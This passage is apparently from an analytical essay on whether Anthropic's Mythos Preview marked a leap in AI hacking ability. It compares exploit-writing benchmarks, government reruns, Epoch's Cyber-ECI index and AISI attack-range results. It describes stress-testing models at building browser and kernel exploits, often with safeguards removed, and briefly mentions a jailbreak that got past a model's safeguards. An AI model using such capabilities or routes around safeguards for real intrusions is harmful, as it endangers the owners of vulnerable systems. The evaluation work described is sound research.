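Neither motive shows how good the model was. If a company would make the same announcement whether or not its model was a large advance, the announcement is not evidence either way. That supports Newport's advice to disregard AI companies' claims until someone can verify them, but it does not support the claim that the model was not a large advance. The capacity theory, if true, might even support Anthropic's account, because a model that is unusually expensive to run is probably large, and larger models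 are usually more capable.

Others besides Anthropic also have an interest in how these capabilities are judged. Swire notes that corporate security chiefs and security vendors have a rational incentive to stress severe consequences. AISLE's conclusion that the advantage lies in "the system, not the model" suits its own business, since it sells such systems.

### GPT-5.5 came out and there was no catastrophe

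According to Epoch AI, some sceptics argued that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of tests and that GPT-5.5's launch had not led to a cyber catastrophe. The argument holds only if the two models were equally capable, which is doubtful because some of those tests used the early version of Mythos Preview and others were close to saturated. It also holds only if such a capable model, once widely available, would have caused a visible catastrophe by the time Epoch AI published its essay. GPT-5.5 had then been available for at least four weeks.

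A quiet period is stronger evidence that a model is harmless if a dangerous model would probably have caused a visible catastrophe by now. Suppose someone thinks a model is equally likely to be dangerous or harmless, and that a harmless model had no chance of causing a catastrophe. If a dangerous model had a 90 percent chance of causing one by now, the quiet should lower their estimate that the model is dangerous from 50 to about 9 percent. If that chance was 20 percent, their estimate should fall only to about 44 percent.

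The chance may have been low for several reasons. Wiblin suggests that safeguards may have been working, most breaches may still be undetected, and attackers may be slow to change their habits. Criminals whose methods already make money have little reason to rebuild them within weeks.

Evidence from a model with safeguards reflects the safeguards as much as the model's capabilities. But safeguards can fail. Masnick and Gellis (2026) report that Anthropic shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days after their release, when the US government imposed export controls over a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. The easier safeguards are to bypass, the less they can explain the lack of visible attacks.

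Defensive work prompted by the warning could also have helped prevent a catastrophe. But that work probably explains little of the lack of a catastrophe up to June if Schneier was right that almost none of the flaws had a patch.

Ottenheimer argues instead that attackers were never short of bugs, since they already had automated tools, public lists of known flaws and millions of unpatched machines. If he is right, even a model as good as Anthropic described might change little. That would support the sceptics' doubts about the danger, but it would not show that Anthropic had exaggerated the model's capabilities.

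The absence of a catastrophe therefore counts against Friedman's prediction much more than against Anthropic's claim of a leap. A stronger test would be the release of an open-weight model that matched Mythos Preview at writing exploits and whose users could remove any safeguards. If successful attacks did not rise above their earlier trend in the year after its release, the danger would look overstated. If investigators traced a large rise in break-ins to the model, the sceptics would have been wrong to be reassured by the absence of a catastrophe after GPT-5.5.

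## Tests of building working exploits

Anthropic's Firefox experiment compared only Anthropic's own models, and nearly all of Mythos Preview's successes came from two bugs. ExploitBench and ExploitGym, the two academic benchmarks from May 2026, cover many more bugs and include models from other companies. Cheng and colleagues also reported results from a third test, SCONE-bench, in which models steal simulated money from programs on a blockchain. They wrote that no public exploit benchmark had been hard enough in April to measure what Mythos Preview could do.

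Mythos Preview had the highest total in all three tests. Its lead over GPT-5.5 was very large in ExploitBench and moderate in ExploitGym. SCONE-bench did not include GPT-5.5.

### Sixteen steps to control of Chrome's engine

Many benchmarks count a crash as a success, although it is only the start of an exploit. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) is designed to measure how far models get after the crash. It contains 41 flaws that Google had already fixed in V8, the engine that runs the code on web pages in Chrome and Edge. V8 is a hard target, and Google offers $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working exploit for any one of these flaws.

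For each flaw, the model gets the vulnerable source code, a short description and the patch that fixed it. It can use a debugger and rebuild V8 to study how the engine behaves. It does not get an input that triggers the flaw, but the patch shows where the mistake was, so the test involves almost no discovery.

V8's usual defences stay on. One of them is a sandbox that isolates the memory holding a web page's objects, so that a flaw in V8 does not give an attacker access to the rest of the browser process. Lee and Brumley divide the route to arbitrary code execution into 16 capabilities on five tiers. The table covers three of the models and gives the number of flaws, out of 41, on which each model reached each tier in the baseline variant of the test. It counts the best of three runs, which is more generous than pass@1.

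| What the model achieved | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 5: ran the faulty code | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Tier 4: triggered the flaw, for example by a crash | 37 | 27 | 24 |
| Tier 3: gained some control of memory inside the sandbox | 35 | 13 | 12 |
| Tier 2: got at memory outside the sandbox | 21 | 2 | 0 |
| Tier 1: redirected the program | 18 | 1 | 0 |
| Tier 1: arbitrary code execution | 18 | 0 | 0 |

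A program grades every attempt, with no human or AI judge. To check that an exploit can read protected memory, for instance, the program puts a random number there and checks whether the exploit returns it. It repeats the check three times with different memory layouts and gives credit only if the exploit passes every time.

Each run lasts up to 300 turns. In each turn, the model thinks once and uses one tool. Lee and Brumley chose to limit turns because a spending limit would penalise expensive models and a time limit would penalise slow ones. In the baseline variant, the model works without interruption. In the nudged variant, the test software reminds the model to submit after 50 turns without a submission, warns it when it has used three quarters of its turns, and asks it to continue if it stops early.

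With nudges, Mythos Preview achieved arbitrary code execution on 16 flaws, slightly fewer than in the baseline. The flaws were not all the same in the two variants, and Cheng and colleagues count 21 in total. None of the eight publicly available models achieved code execution in either variant. GPT-5.5 achieved it on one flaw when Lee and Brumley ran it inside Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool. A week later, Cheng and colleagues reported that the leaderboard count for such a tool was two flaws.

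Mythos Preview's 18 baseline successes involved several parts of V8, so they cannot all depend on a couple of convenient bugs, a possibility the Firefox test left open.

They also hold up after accounting for price. A Mythos Preview run cost $204 on average and a GPT-5.5 run $51. Lee and Brumley ran GPT-5.5 nine times on each flaw (three baseline, three nudged and three in Codex), which cost about $385 per flaw and produced one exploit overall. Mythos Preview typically succeeded in two runs out of three on the flaws it could exploit, so a single run at each flaw would have produced roughly a dozen exploits for about half the money. The whole baseline test of Mythos Preview cost about $25,000, or about $1,400 for each flaw it exploited.

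Memorisation is harder to rule out, since the flaws were public and people had written about them. Copying an address from an old exploit does not work because the memory layouts change, and 429 submissions with fixed addresses received no credit for those addresses. But a model could still remember a sound method. Lee and Brumley saw models reuse general techniques, much as human researchers do, and they do not claim to have ruled out memorisation in every case.

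One of Mythos Preview's exploits is difficult to explain that way. It worked almost every time, while the known public exploits for the same flaw worked only some of the time. Lee knew of no public information on the technique it used, which Lee and the developer of an earlier exploit had discussed privately and dismissed as too complex.

The two accounts of who ran the tests conflict. Cheng and colleagues write that Anthropic ran all the Claude models and gave the results and transcripts to Lee and Brumley, who verified them. Lee and Brumley write that they alone conducted the experiments and that Anthropic provided only credits. The conflict matters less because the tests were graded automatically rather than by human judges. However, Epoch AI found that the public data omitted the April version's runs, so outsiders could not check those transcripts.

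### Government reruns and later scores

The best independent check comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models. It wrote its own version of ExploitBench, closely matched to the original, and ran it with nudges and a limit of 300 messages. It tested the American models with their external safeguards off, so that blocked requests would not lower their scores. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports the percentage of available capabilities each model demonstrated:

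| Model | Score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 57.2 | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7 | 1.1 |
| Opus 4.8 | 38.1 | 1.1 |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 21.4 | 0.9 |

The 16.5-point gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 is about ten times the standard error of the difference, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The gap is larger on the benchmark's own leaderboard, where, according to the technology news site The Decoder, Mythos Preview averaged 9.90 of 16 capabilities (62 percent) and GPT-5.5 at best 5.51 (34 percent). Lee and Brumley used GPT-5.5 through its general public interface, which may explain part of the difference if OpenAI's safeguards sometimes interfered.

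Averaging also makes the two models look closer than they are on the hardest steps. A model earns points for reaching the faulty code and causing a crash, which GPT-5.5 could often do, but the gap between the models is widest in escaping the sandbox. CAISI's overall score does not show how many times each model achieved arbitrary code execution.

In July, the British AI Security Institute and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it scored 32 percent on ExploitBench and achieved arbitrary code execution on none of the 41 flaws. The most capable models achieved it on 20 of 41 on average. Government testers therefore also saw leading models exploit about half of these flaws, though this does not confirm Mythos Preview's own result of 21. GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent in this report and 21.4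 percent in the earlier government report, so a difference of two or three points between reports means little.

OpenAI later reported that GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench while using about a third of the output tokens. Penligent's *GPT-5.6 vs Claude Mythos for Cybersecurity*, a vendor's blog post, gives OpenAI's figures as 73.5 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, 74.2 percent for Mythos Preview and 78 percent for Mythos 5. CAISI had given Mythos Preview 57.2 percent, so OpenAI must have run or scored the test differently. OpenAI's figures can be compared with each other, but not with CAISI's.

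### Real flaws in 898 tasks

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) is much broader and less detailed. It contains 898 tasks built from real flaws that software makers had already fixed: 520 in ordinary programs such as FFmpeg, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. University researchers designed the benchmark. Their co-authors at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on the design and helped with model access and some of the experiments. One of these co-authors was Nicholas Carlini, the first author of Anthropic's April account of Mythos Preview.

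The model gets the source code, a description of the flaw, an input that triggers it and a running copy of the program to attack, but not the patch. It has two hours and one attempt. In the main experiment, the standard defences are off. To succeed, the model has to retrieve a secret string that it can reach only by running code with privileges it should not have.

To pass, a model must get the string by exploiting the flaw it was assigned. An AI judge checks this by reading the record of the attempt. Old software often contains several flaws, some easier to exploit than the assigned one, and a model may know about them from its training data. If models could use any flaw, comparing them would partly measure which ones happened upon an easier one. The requirement also makes the results more useful to defenders who want to know how serious a particular flaw is.

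Wang and colleagues therefore count total captures separately. They also reran the successful tasks with standard defences on.

| Model | Assigned flaw | Any flaw | Assigned flaw, defences on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 157 | 226 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 210 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 65 | 3 |
| Opus 4.6 | 15 | 36 | 0 |

The jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview is about tenfold. Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 is much smaller, at 31 percent on the assigned flaws, but it is probably not luck. The two models solved 91 of the same tasks, while Mythos Preview alone solved another 66 and GPT-5.5 alone solved another 29. Two equally good models would produce a split this lopsided less than one time in a thousand.

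Mythos Preview's lead shrinks to 8 percent when captures through any flaw count. This count is arguably the better measure of danger, because an attacker would not care which flaw worked. It also gives some evidence of how well the models find flaws. Usually the model found a more powerful flaw near the assigned one and switched to it. Less often, it rejected the assigned flaw as useless and searched the program for another. GPT-5.5 made 90 captures through unassigned flaws and Mythos Preview made 69. This is only weak evidence that GPT-5.5 was better at finding flaws, because some of the captures may have relied on memorized flaws.

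Turning the defences on widened Mythos Preview's lead instead. Both models lost most of their exploits, but Mythos Preview kept 45 and GPT-5.5 kept 21. In V8, they kept 17 and 3 respectively, which fits the ExploitBench results. Sceptics had objected that Anthropic's Firefox test left out important defences. In ExploitGym, leaving defences out made both models look more dangerous, but it also made Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5, its closest rival, look smaller than it was.

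GPT-5.5 did better on the Linux kernel, where it exploited 22 assigned flaws to Mythos Preview's 12. With defences on, it exploited 8 to Mythos Preview's 3. Wang and colleagues consider kernel exploits an especially strong sign of advanced ability, because other processes disturb the kernel's memory, many flaws depend on timing, and a crash leaves little information. Cheng and colleagues write that Mythos Preview consistently outperformed every other model and was one of only two able to exploit the kernel frequently, without mentioning that the other, GPT-5.5, did so almost twice as often.

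Test conditions differed between the models. Anthropic ran the trials of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6. Each model used its developer's recommended coding tool, Claude Code for Anthropic's models and Codex for OpenAI's. Wang and colleagues say that Mythos Preview also had an extra file of instructions, but Cheng and colleagues say that all models had identical prompts. In ExploitBench, nudges raised the number of flaws on which GPT-5.5 reached tier 3 from 13 to 22, but lowered it for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro from 16 to 8. Differences in tools and instructions could therefore account for some of the 37-task gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. They could hardly account for the gap between Mythos Preview's 157 tasks and Opus 4.6's 15, since both models ran in Claude Code.

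The trials Anthropic ran were also judged differently. For most models, one judge based on GPT-5.5 and another based on Claude scored each capture, and people settled disagreements. Only the Claude judge scored Anthropic's trials. When Wang and colleagues compared the judges with human experts on 58 attempts, the GPT-5.5 judge made no mistakes. The Claude judge's only mistakes were accepting two of the 28 exploits that had used the wrong flaw, or about 7 percent. At that rate, about five of Mythos Preview's 157 successes would be wrong, too few to change the ranking.

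The two-hour limit also constrained the models. GPT-5.5 reached it on 36 percent of tasks and Mythos Preview on 24 percent. When given six hours, Mythos Preview kept succeeding on more tasks, while Opus 4.6 stopped improving after about half an hour. GPT-5.5 might have gained as much as Mythos Preview from the extra time, but Wang and colleagues did not test this. They also give no cost for Mythos Preview, so ExploitGym, unlike ExploitBench, cannot be used to compare how many exploits each model produces for the same money.

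None of the models came close to the maximum score, even excluding flaws that nobody could exploit. The benchmark's creators told Epoch AI that 60 to 70 percent of the flaws probably permit code execution with defences off, so a perfect score would be between 540 and 630.

Wang and colleagues had special access that removed the developers' filters. When they turned OpenAI's default filters back on, the filters blocked GPT-5.5 before its first action in 88 percent of tasks, and in the rest it never got past initial exploration. GPT-5.5 achieved its 120 successes for vetted researchers, and an ordinary user making the same requests would have got none of those successes.

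In June, OpenAI released GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.5 for security work, to verified defenders. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* reports that the model scored 39.5 percent on ExploitGym. Mythos Preview's 157 successes give it a score of 17.5 percent, but nothing suggests that OpenAI used the same time limit and instructions, so the scores are not good evidence that the new model was twice as capable. Anthropic first included ExploitGym in a system card with Claude Opus 5. In a later card, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Opus 5 on both ExploitGym and ExploitBench, so its most capable line of models has kept an advantage over its other models.

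### Stealing from smart contracts

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds and transfers money. A flaw in its code may let a thief take that money. In SCONE-bench, the model gets a contract's code and has to find a flaw and write an exploit that takes the money in a simulation. This tests discovery and exploitation together, whereas in the other two benchmarks the model is told which flaw to use.

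Anthropic developed the test with its fellows programme and MATS, a research training programme. The original version had 405 contracts that thieves robbed between 2020 and 2025. For Mythos Preview, Cheng and colleagues used an updated set of 12, all from thefts reported after 1 January 2026, the latest date covered by any tested model's training data. Memorisation is therefore much less of a concern than in ExploitBench. They gave each model eight attempts per contract and converted what it stole into dollars at the exchange rate on the day of the real theft.

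Mythos Preview exploited all 12 contracts and took $35 million, while the next-best model took about $20 million. Most of the difference came from contracts that the others could not exploit at all. No other model exploited one called Makina, and only Opus 4.7 also exploited one called Truebit.

This is the weakest of the three results. The dollar figure depends on how much money each contract held, and in a set of 12, one contract holding a lot of money can add millions to a model's total. Allowing eight attempts also hides how often a model fails on a single attempt. Anthropic helped build the test and ran it. It included only its own models, so the result cannot support a claim about GPT-5.5. Anthropic did publish the contracts and the software for running the test so that others can try it on models they have access to.

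Cheng and colleagues report that simulated revenue had been doubling every 0.7 months since Claude Opus 4.5, and they describe the newer models they tested, including Mythos Preview, as following that trend. Even taken at face value, then, the revenue does not show a break in the trend. The updated set can also measure little further progress, because Mythos Preview already exploited everything in it.

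### From a test to an attack

The V8 and ExploitGym tasks start with a flaw that someone else has found, so they do not measure how often Mythos Preview would find a new one. A high score is most relevant to attacks on people who have not installed a fix. ExploitGym also leaves out Windows, iOS and Android.

Cheng and colleagues describe arbitrary code execution in ExploitBench as roughly like taking over one browser tab. As in the Firefox test, the target does not include the browser's outer sandbox. Lee and Brumley do not test whether an exploit would work if the attacker did not know the machine's exact software version, or whether it could avoid security software and remain on the machine afterwards. They warn against reading their scores as the success rate of real attacks.

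*AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (Axios, July 2026) reported that other organisations, including Wiz and Vals AI, were developing benchmarks closer to real intrusions because isolated tasks no longer showed how the best models behave in realistic settings. The new benchmarks would test operations such as gaining higher privileges and reaching a restricted network.

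## How Epoch combined the benchmarks into one index

Mythos Preview scores higher than GPT-5.5 on both ExploitBench and ExploitGym, but by very different margins. A single benchmark is a poor guide to whether a model arrived earlier than past progress would suggest. Epoch AI wanted one scale for all the leading models since early 2025, but it could not create one by averaging each model's percentages.

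Companies have not run all their models on the same tests. OpenAI, for example, reports results on private cyber ranges for its own models. Comparing simple averages would therefore rank a weak model that averaged 90 percent on only easy tests above a strong one that averaged 40 percent on only hard tests. Even on shared tests, a percentage point can represent different amounts of progress. A rise from 97 to 98 percent on a saturated benchmark may be noise, while a rise from 0 to 10 percent on a very hard one may reflect a large gain in skill.

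### Ability, difficulty and slope

The method comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch's general measure of how capable AI models are. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the mathematics. It resembles item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different exams. The central equation is:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

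Here m is a model, b is a benchmark, and score(m, b) is the share of the benchmark, between 0 and 1, that the model should get right. C_m is the model's ability and D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, both on the same scale. α_b is the benchmark's slope, which controls how quickly scores rise with ability. σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that converts any number into one between 0 and 1.

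A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the slope with two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of about 145. On WeirdML, a test of machine-learning tasks with a slope of 0.08, a model needs about 35 more points of ability to raise its score from 20 to 80 percent. On ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles with a slope of 0.21, it needs only about 13. A steep benchmark separates models well only when their ability is close to its difficulty.

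A computer finds the abilities, difficulties and slopes by searching for the values that minimise the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on extreme values. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Scores from models tested on both an easy and a hard benchmark show how much the two differ in difficulty, so models that were never tested on the same benchmark can still be compared. The equation does not include release dates or computing power, so it does not assume that newer or larger models are better.

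The units are arbitrary, because the predictions would stay the same if Epoch added ten to every ability and difficulty, or doubled them all and halved the slopes. Epoch therefore sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150.

### Adapting the index to hacking

Epoch also publishes versions of the index for particular fields, such as mathematics. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that Epoch normally builds these by keeping the difficulties and slopes from the general index and re-estimating each model's ability from its scores in one field. The general index included almost no hacking benchmarks, so Epoch first fitted a new index that added 34 cyber benchmarks to the general ones. It then kept the new index's difficulties and slopes and re-estimated each model's ability from its cyber scores.

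The June essay describes "about fifteen" benchmarks, but its list comes to 34 if each difficulty level, cyber range and test set-up counts separately.

| Type | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag tasks | the AI Security Institute's four difficulty levels, Cybench, InterCode-CTF, OpenAI's own set |
| Cyber ranges | the institute's The Last Ones and Cooling Tower, OpenAI's 15 ranges, CyScenarioBench |
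| Crashes and exploits | CyberGym, CVE-Bench, ExploitBench, ExploitGym, SCONE-bench, XBOW-Web |
| Command line | NL2Bash |
| Defence | CTI-REALM |

Most of these tests reward breaking into something. In NL2Bash, models turn plain-language requests into command-line instructions, a basic skill for both attackers and defenders. Only CTI-REALM, from Microsoft, is explicitly about defence. In it, models read reports on attackers' methods and write rules to detect those methods in a system's logs.

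Many of the tests also involve discovery. In capture-the-flag tasks and cyber ranges, models generally have to find weaknesses as well as exploit them. The same is true of SCONE-bench and OpenAI's version of CVE-Bench, in which the model attacks a web application without seeing its source code or a description of the flaw. But these tests score the two skills together, so none of them separately measures how well a model finds flaws.

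### Choices in the data

Some of the benchmarks include impossible tasks, so Epoch had to decide what score to count as perfect. It set the cap at 95 percent for CyberGym, which raises Mythos Preview's score from 83.1 percent to 87.5 percent. For ExploitGym it used 65 percent, the middle of the range that the benchmark's creators had suggested.

The number of attempts also varied. Most scores are pass@1, but SCONE-bench counts a success in any of eight attempts, OpenAI's capture-the-flag set in any of twelve, and OpenAI's ranges in any of sixteen. This would badly distort a plain average, but it distorts the index less because extra attempts make a test easier for every model, and the estimate of the test's difficulty falls to match. Extra attempts also make a test saturate sooner. With eight independent attempts, a model with a 30 percent chance of success on each has a 94 percent chance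 of succeeding at least once.

Epoch read several results off published charts, including many of the AI Security Institute's. Small reading errors matter little in the middle of the logistic curve but more near 0 or 100 percent, where the curve is nearly flat and a small change in score can correspond to a large change in ability.

The index includes Cooling Tower but not Mythos Preview's result on it. Epoch scores the institute's ranges by the average share of steps completed, and the institute had not published that average for the April version. Leaving the result out probably lowered Mythos Preview's score, since its three complete runs in ten guarantee an average of at least 30 percent and no other model completed a run.

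The SCONE-bench figure is more doubtful. Epoch describes the benchmark as the original 405 contracts, but gives Mythos Preview 100 percent because Anthropic wrote that the model had exploited every vulnerability tested. Anthropic had tested it on the updated set of 12. If the other models' percentages come from the original 405, the index combines results from two different tests as if they were one. The direction of the error is unclear, because the 12 newer contracts may have been harder or easier than the rest.

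Even a reliable score of 100 percent would give little information about how far ahead a model is. The logistic curve approaches 100 percent without reaching it, so any sufficiently high ability fits that score almost equally well.

### ExploitGym as an example

A cap of 65 percent means a perfect model would solve 0.65 × 898 = 583.7 of ExploitGym's tasks. Each model's adjusted score is the number of tasks that Wang and colleagues counted as solved, divided by 583.7. The last column converts that score p into log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which reverses the logistic function.

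| Model | Tasks solved | Adjusted score | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 157 | 26.9% | −1.00 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 20.6% | −1.35 |
| Opus 4.6 | 15 | 2.6% | −3.64 |

In Epoch's equation, a model's log-odds on a benchmark equal α_b(C_m − D_b), where α_b is the benchmark's slope, C_m is the model's ability, and D_b is the benchmark's difficulty. The difficulty cancels out when two models are compared on the same benchmark, so their log-odds differ by the slope times the difference in their abilities.

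On ExploitGym, GPT-5.5 scores 18.0 percentage points above Opus 4.6 and 6.3 below Mythos Preview, so the first gap is nearly three times the second. In log-odds the gaps are 2.28 and 0.35, a ratio of about six and a half, because GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are almost ten times those of Opus 4.6, while Mythos Preview's are only 1.4 times those of GPT-5.5. On this benchmark alone, GPT-5.5 is about 87 percent of the way from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview in log-odds.

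The cap hardly affects this. The two gaps would be 2.21 and 0.32 without a cap, and 2.36 and 0.39 with a cap of 50 percent. Epoch also found that its results were similar with any cap of 50 percent or more.

Epoch fits the full index to the scores themselves rather than simply adding up such gaps. Many low ability values would predict a score close to Opus 4.6's 2.6 percent, so Opus 4.6's position in the index depends more on its other results.

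### What "seven months ahead" means

Epoch drew a straight line through Cyber-ECI scores since early 2025. It estimated that the April version of Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of that line (90 percent confidence interval 3 to 13 months) and that GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months).

A model is seven months ahead if the trend line reaches its score seven months after its release. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and the earlier trend would have reached its score in early November, with an interval from July 2026 to May 2027. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, and the trend would have reached its score in late July. The two models were therefore about three and a half months of progress apart on that trend.

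The arbitrary units do not affect these figures. The number of months is a model's height above the line divided by the line's slope, and stretching the scale would multiply both by the same factor. Epoch AI found that the best scores on its general index had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, seven months of progress is about 8 points, or two fifths of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

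Epoch warns against using its domain-specific indexes to compare long-run progress between fields, because the method scales them all to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. For instance, the Cyber-ECI cannot show that hacking skill has grown faster than mathematical skill, though it can detect a sudden jump by one model.

Both intervals lie entirely above zero, so both models were probably ahead of the line. The size of Mythos Preview's lead is much less certain. The model may have been only three months ahead, which would make it a good model that came somewhat early, or as many as thirteen.

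The intervals overlap between 3 and 5 months, but this does not show that the two models were equally good. Testing that would require an interval for the difference between them, which the essay does not give. As a rough guide, if the errors were independent and followed a bell curve, there would be a little over a 90 percent chance that Mythos Preview was further ahead of the trend than GPT-5.5. However, the errors are partly shared. For example, if Epoch drew the trend line too low, both models would look too far ahead, but the difference between them would change little.

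### Does the jump depend on the choice of tests?

Much of Mythos Preview's lead comes from four sources that Epoch names: ExploitGym, ExploitBench, the AI Security Institute's ranges and SCONE-bench. *How good is Mythos?*, a blog post from May 2026, gives an estimate made without most of them, based on the institute's first results, Microsoft's CTI-REALM and CyberGym. It put Mythos Preview only 0.75 months ahead of the trend, and GPT-5.5 at 1.36 months ahead. Even at the 90th percentile of the estimates, Mythos Preview was 2.6 months ahead.

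The post and Epoch's essay differ in more than their choice of tests. The institute's first results came from a weaker checkpoint of Mythos Preview. The post also fitted a separate trend to each benchmark and took the median, so a big jump on one or two tests would barely have changed its result. These differences could explain much of the gap between 0.75 and 7 months, but nobody can tell from the two published totals how much each contributed. It would have helped to recalculate the index leaving out each of the four sources in turn, but the essay reports no such check. Epoch has since published the processed scores, so outsiders can do this themselves.

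They also disagree about how to interpret the CyberGym results. GPT-5.5 scored 81.8 percent, just below Mythos Preview. The post considers CyberGym unsaturated and treats this near-tie as the strongest evidence against a large jump. Epoch thinks the test is essentially saturated, in which case a tie would be almost no evidence. Epoch argues that the instructions do not make clear that only the given flaw counts, and that, according to Anthropic, the leading models cause a crash at least 95 percent of the time when any flaw counts. If so, many of the remaining failures came from models crashing the program through the wrong flaw. Epoch's argument is stronger, though a saturated test cannot be evidence for a large jump either.

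The benchmarks also cover models unevenly. The scores on CVE-Bench and on OpenAI's capture-the-flag tasks and ranges come from OpenAI's system cards, so these tests help to score OpenAI's models on the index but do not directly compare them with Mythos Preview. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that splitting a benchmark in two roughly doubles its weight. If OpenAI's fifteen ranges enter the index separately, as the count of 34 suggests, they strongly affect the index scores of OpenAI's models.

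This matters more because hacking involves several skills. The equation describes each model with one number, which Ho and colleagues call a simplification. They found that some Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse than predicted on one that involved images. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found a similar pattern with the domain-specific indexes. A model that is unusually good at writing exploits but ordinary at other security work will get a high Cyber-ECI if most of its results come from exploit tests.

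The index is therefore weak evidence about defence. CTI-REALM was the only defensive test, and Epoch had a score on it for the early version of Mythos Preview but not for the April one. *How good is Mythos?* reports that the early version's score was almost exactly on trend. The seven-month figure estimates progress in attacking, mostly in building exploits, and does not show whether Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws.

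### Was the line still straight?

The figure also depends on the date assigned to each model. *How good is Mythos?* objects that analysts date most models from their general release, but date Mythos Preview from an April announcement that gave access only to selected organisations. Claude Fable 5 reached the public two months later, on 9 June, and counting from then would reduce a seven-month lead to about five. Using that date may be too harsh, since Fable 5 was a newer model and its filters blocked most hacking requests. April is the better date for judging when the capability first existed, or even February, when Anthropic began using an early version internally. But other models also exist before their release, so a fair comparison would have to move their dates back as well.

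The result also depends on which models the trend line is based on. Anthropic's version of the general index put Mythos Preview 5 to 7 months ahead, but compared it only with earlier Anthropic models. *How good is Mythos?* used Epoch's code and public scores to include other companies' models, and estimated that Mythos Preview was about one month ahead in general ability, with a range from 1 month behind to 3.7 months ahead. The Cyber-ECI also includes other companies' models, so if its estimate and this one are both roughly right, Mythos Preview stood out much more in hacking than in general ability.

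Finally, Epoch assumed that progress would have continued in a straight line. Ho and colleagues found that this assumption had failed before on the general index. The pace of the best models nearly doubled around April 2024, and a forecast made that September would have underestimated the next year's progress, probably because companies then introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. When they tested their method for detecting accelerations on simulated data that contained none, it raised a false alarm 38 percent of the time on average. The test looked for a lasting change of pace, so that rate does not apply to a single model above the trend line, but it shows how easily noisy scores can look like a break in the trend.

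GPT-5.5 was also above the line, and it came from a different company only sixteen days after Mythos Preview. Two models above the line in the same month could mean that the whole field had begun to move faster, rather than that one model was exceptional. When UK AISI, the British AI Security Institute, published its results for GPT-5.5 and the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, it found it unclear whether they represented "a new, faster trend". If they did, part of the seven months reflects faster progress across the field, and the gap between the two models better measures what was special about Mythos Preview.

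## Whether GPT-5.5 was just as good

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 sixteen days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and many people soon concluded that it could hack just as well. Most of them relied on tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which published results on the two models three times in April and May 2026. The models looked almost equal in the 30 April results, but Mythos Preview was ahead again in the 13 May results.

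### Three reports in about a month

In April, the AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, the institute's simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

On 30 April the institute published its results for GPT-5.5, which completed the same range in two of ten attempts. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* describes a chart on which both models average about 22 steps. In the institute's tests on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4 percent (±8.0) and Mythos Preview 68.6 percent (±8.7). GPT-5.4 scored 52.4 percent and Claude Opus 4.7 48.6 percent, so the two leaders were much closer to each other than to any other model.

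Willison (2026), in *Our evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cyber capabilities*, noted the same day that GPT-5.5 was comparable to Mythos and, unlike Mythos, generally available. Anthropic had estimated that other companies would need 6 to 18 months to release a model with similar skills. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that defenders seemed to be losing that head start. Slashdot quoted an Ars Technica article that swapped the range results, giving GPT-5.5 three successes and Mythos Preview two.

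Schneier repeated the comparison on the morning of 13 May. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* presented new results the same day. The institute had received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower, the industrial range that no model had completed before, in three of ten. GPT-5.5 now had three successes in ten attempts on The Last Ones.

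| Source | Model | Expert tasks | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institute, April | Mythos Preview (early version) | 73% | 3 of 10 | not completed |
| OpenAI's system card, April | GPT-5.5 before release | 66.7% | 1 of 10 | not completed |
| Institute, 30 April | Mythos Preview (early version) | 68.6% | 3 of 10 | not completed |
| Institute, 30 April | GPT-5.5 | 71.4% | 2 of 10 | not completed |
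| Institute, 13 May | Mythos Preview (newer version) | – | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Institute, 13 May | GPT-5.5 | – | 3 of 10 | not completed |

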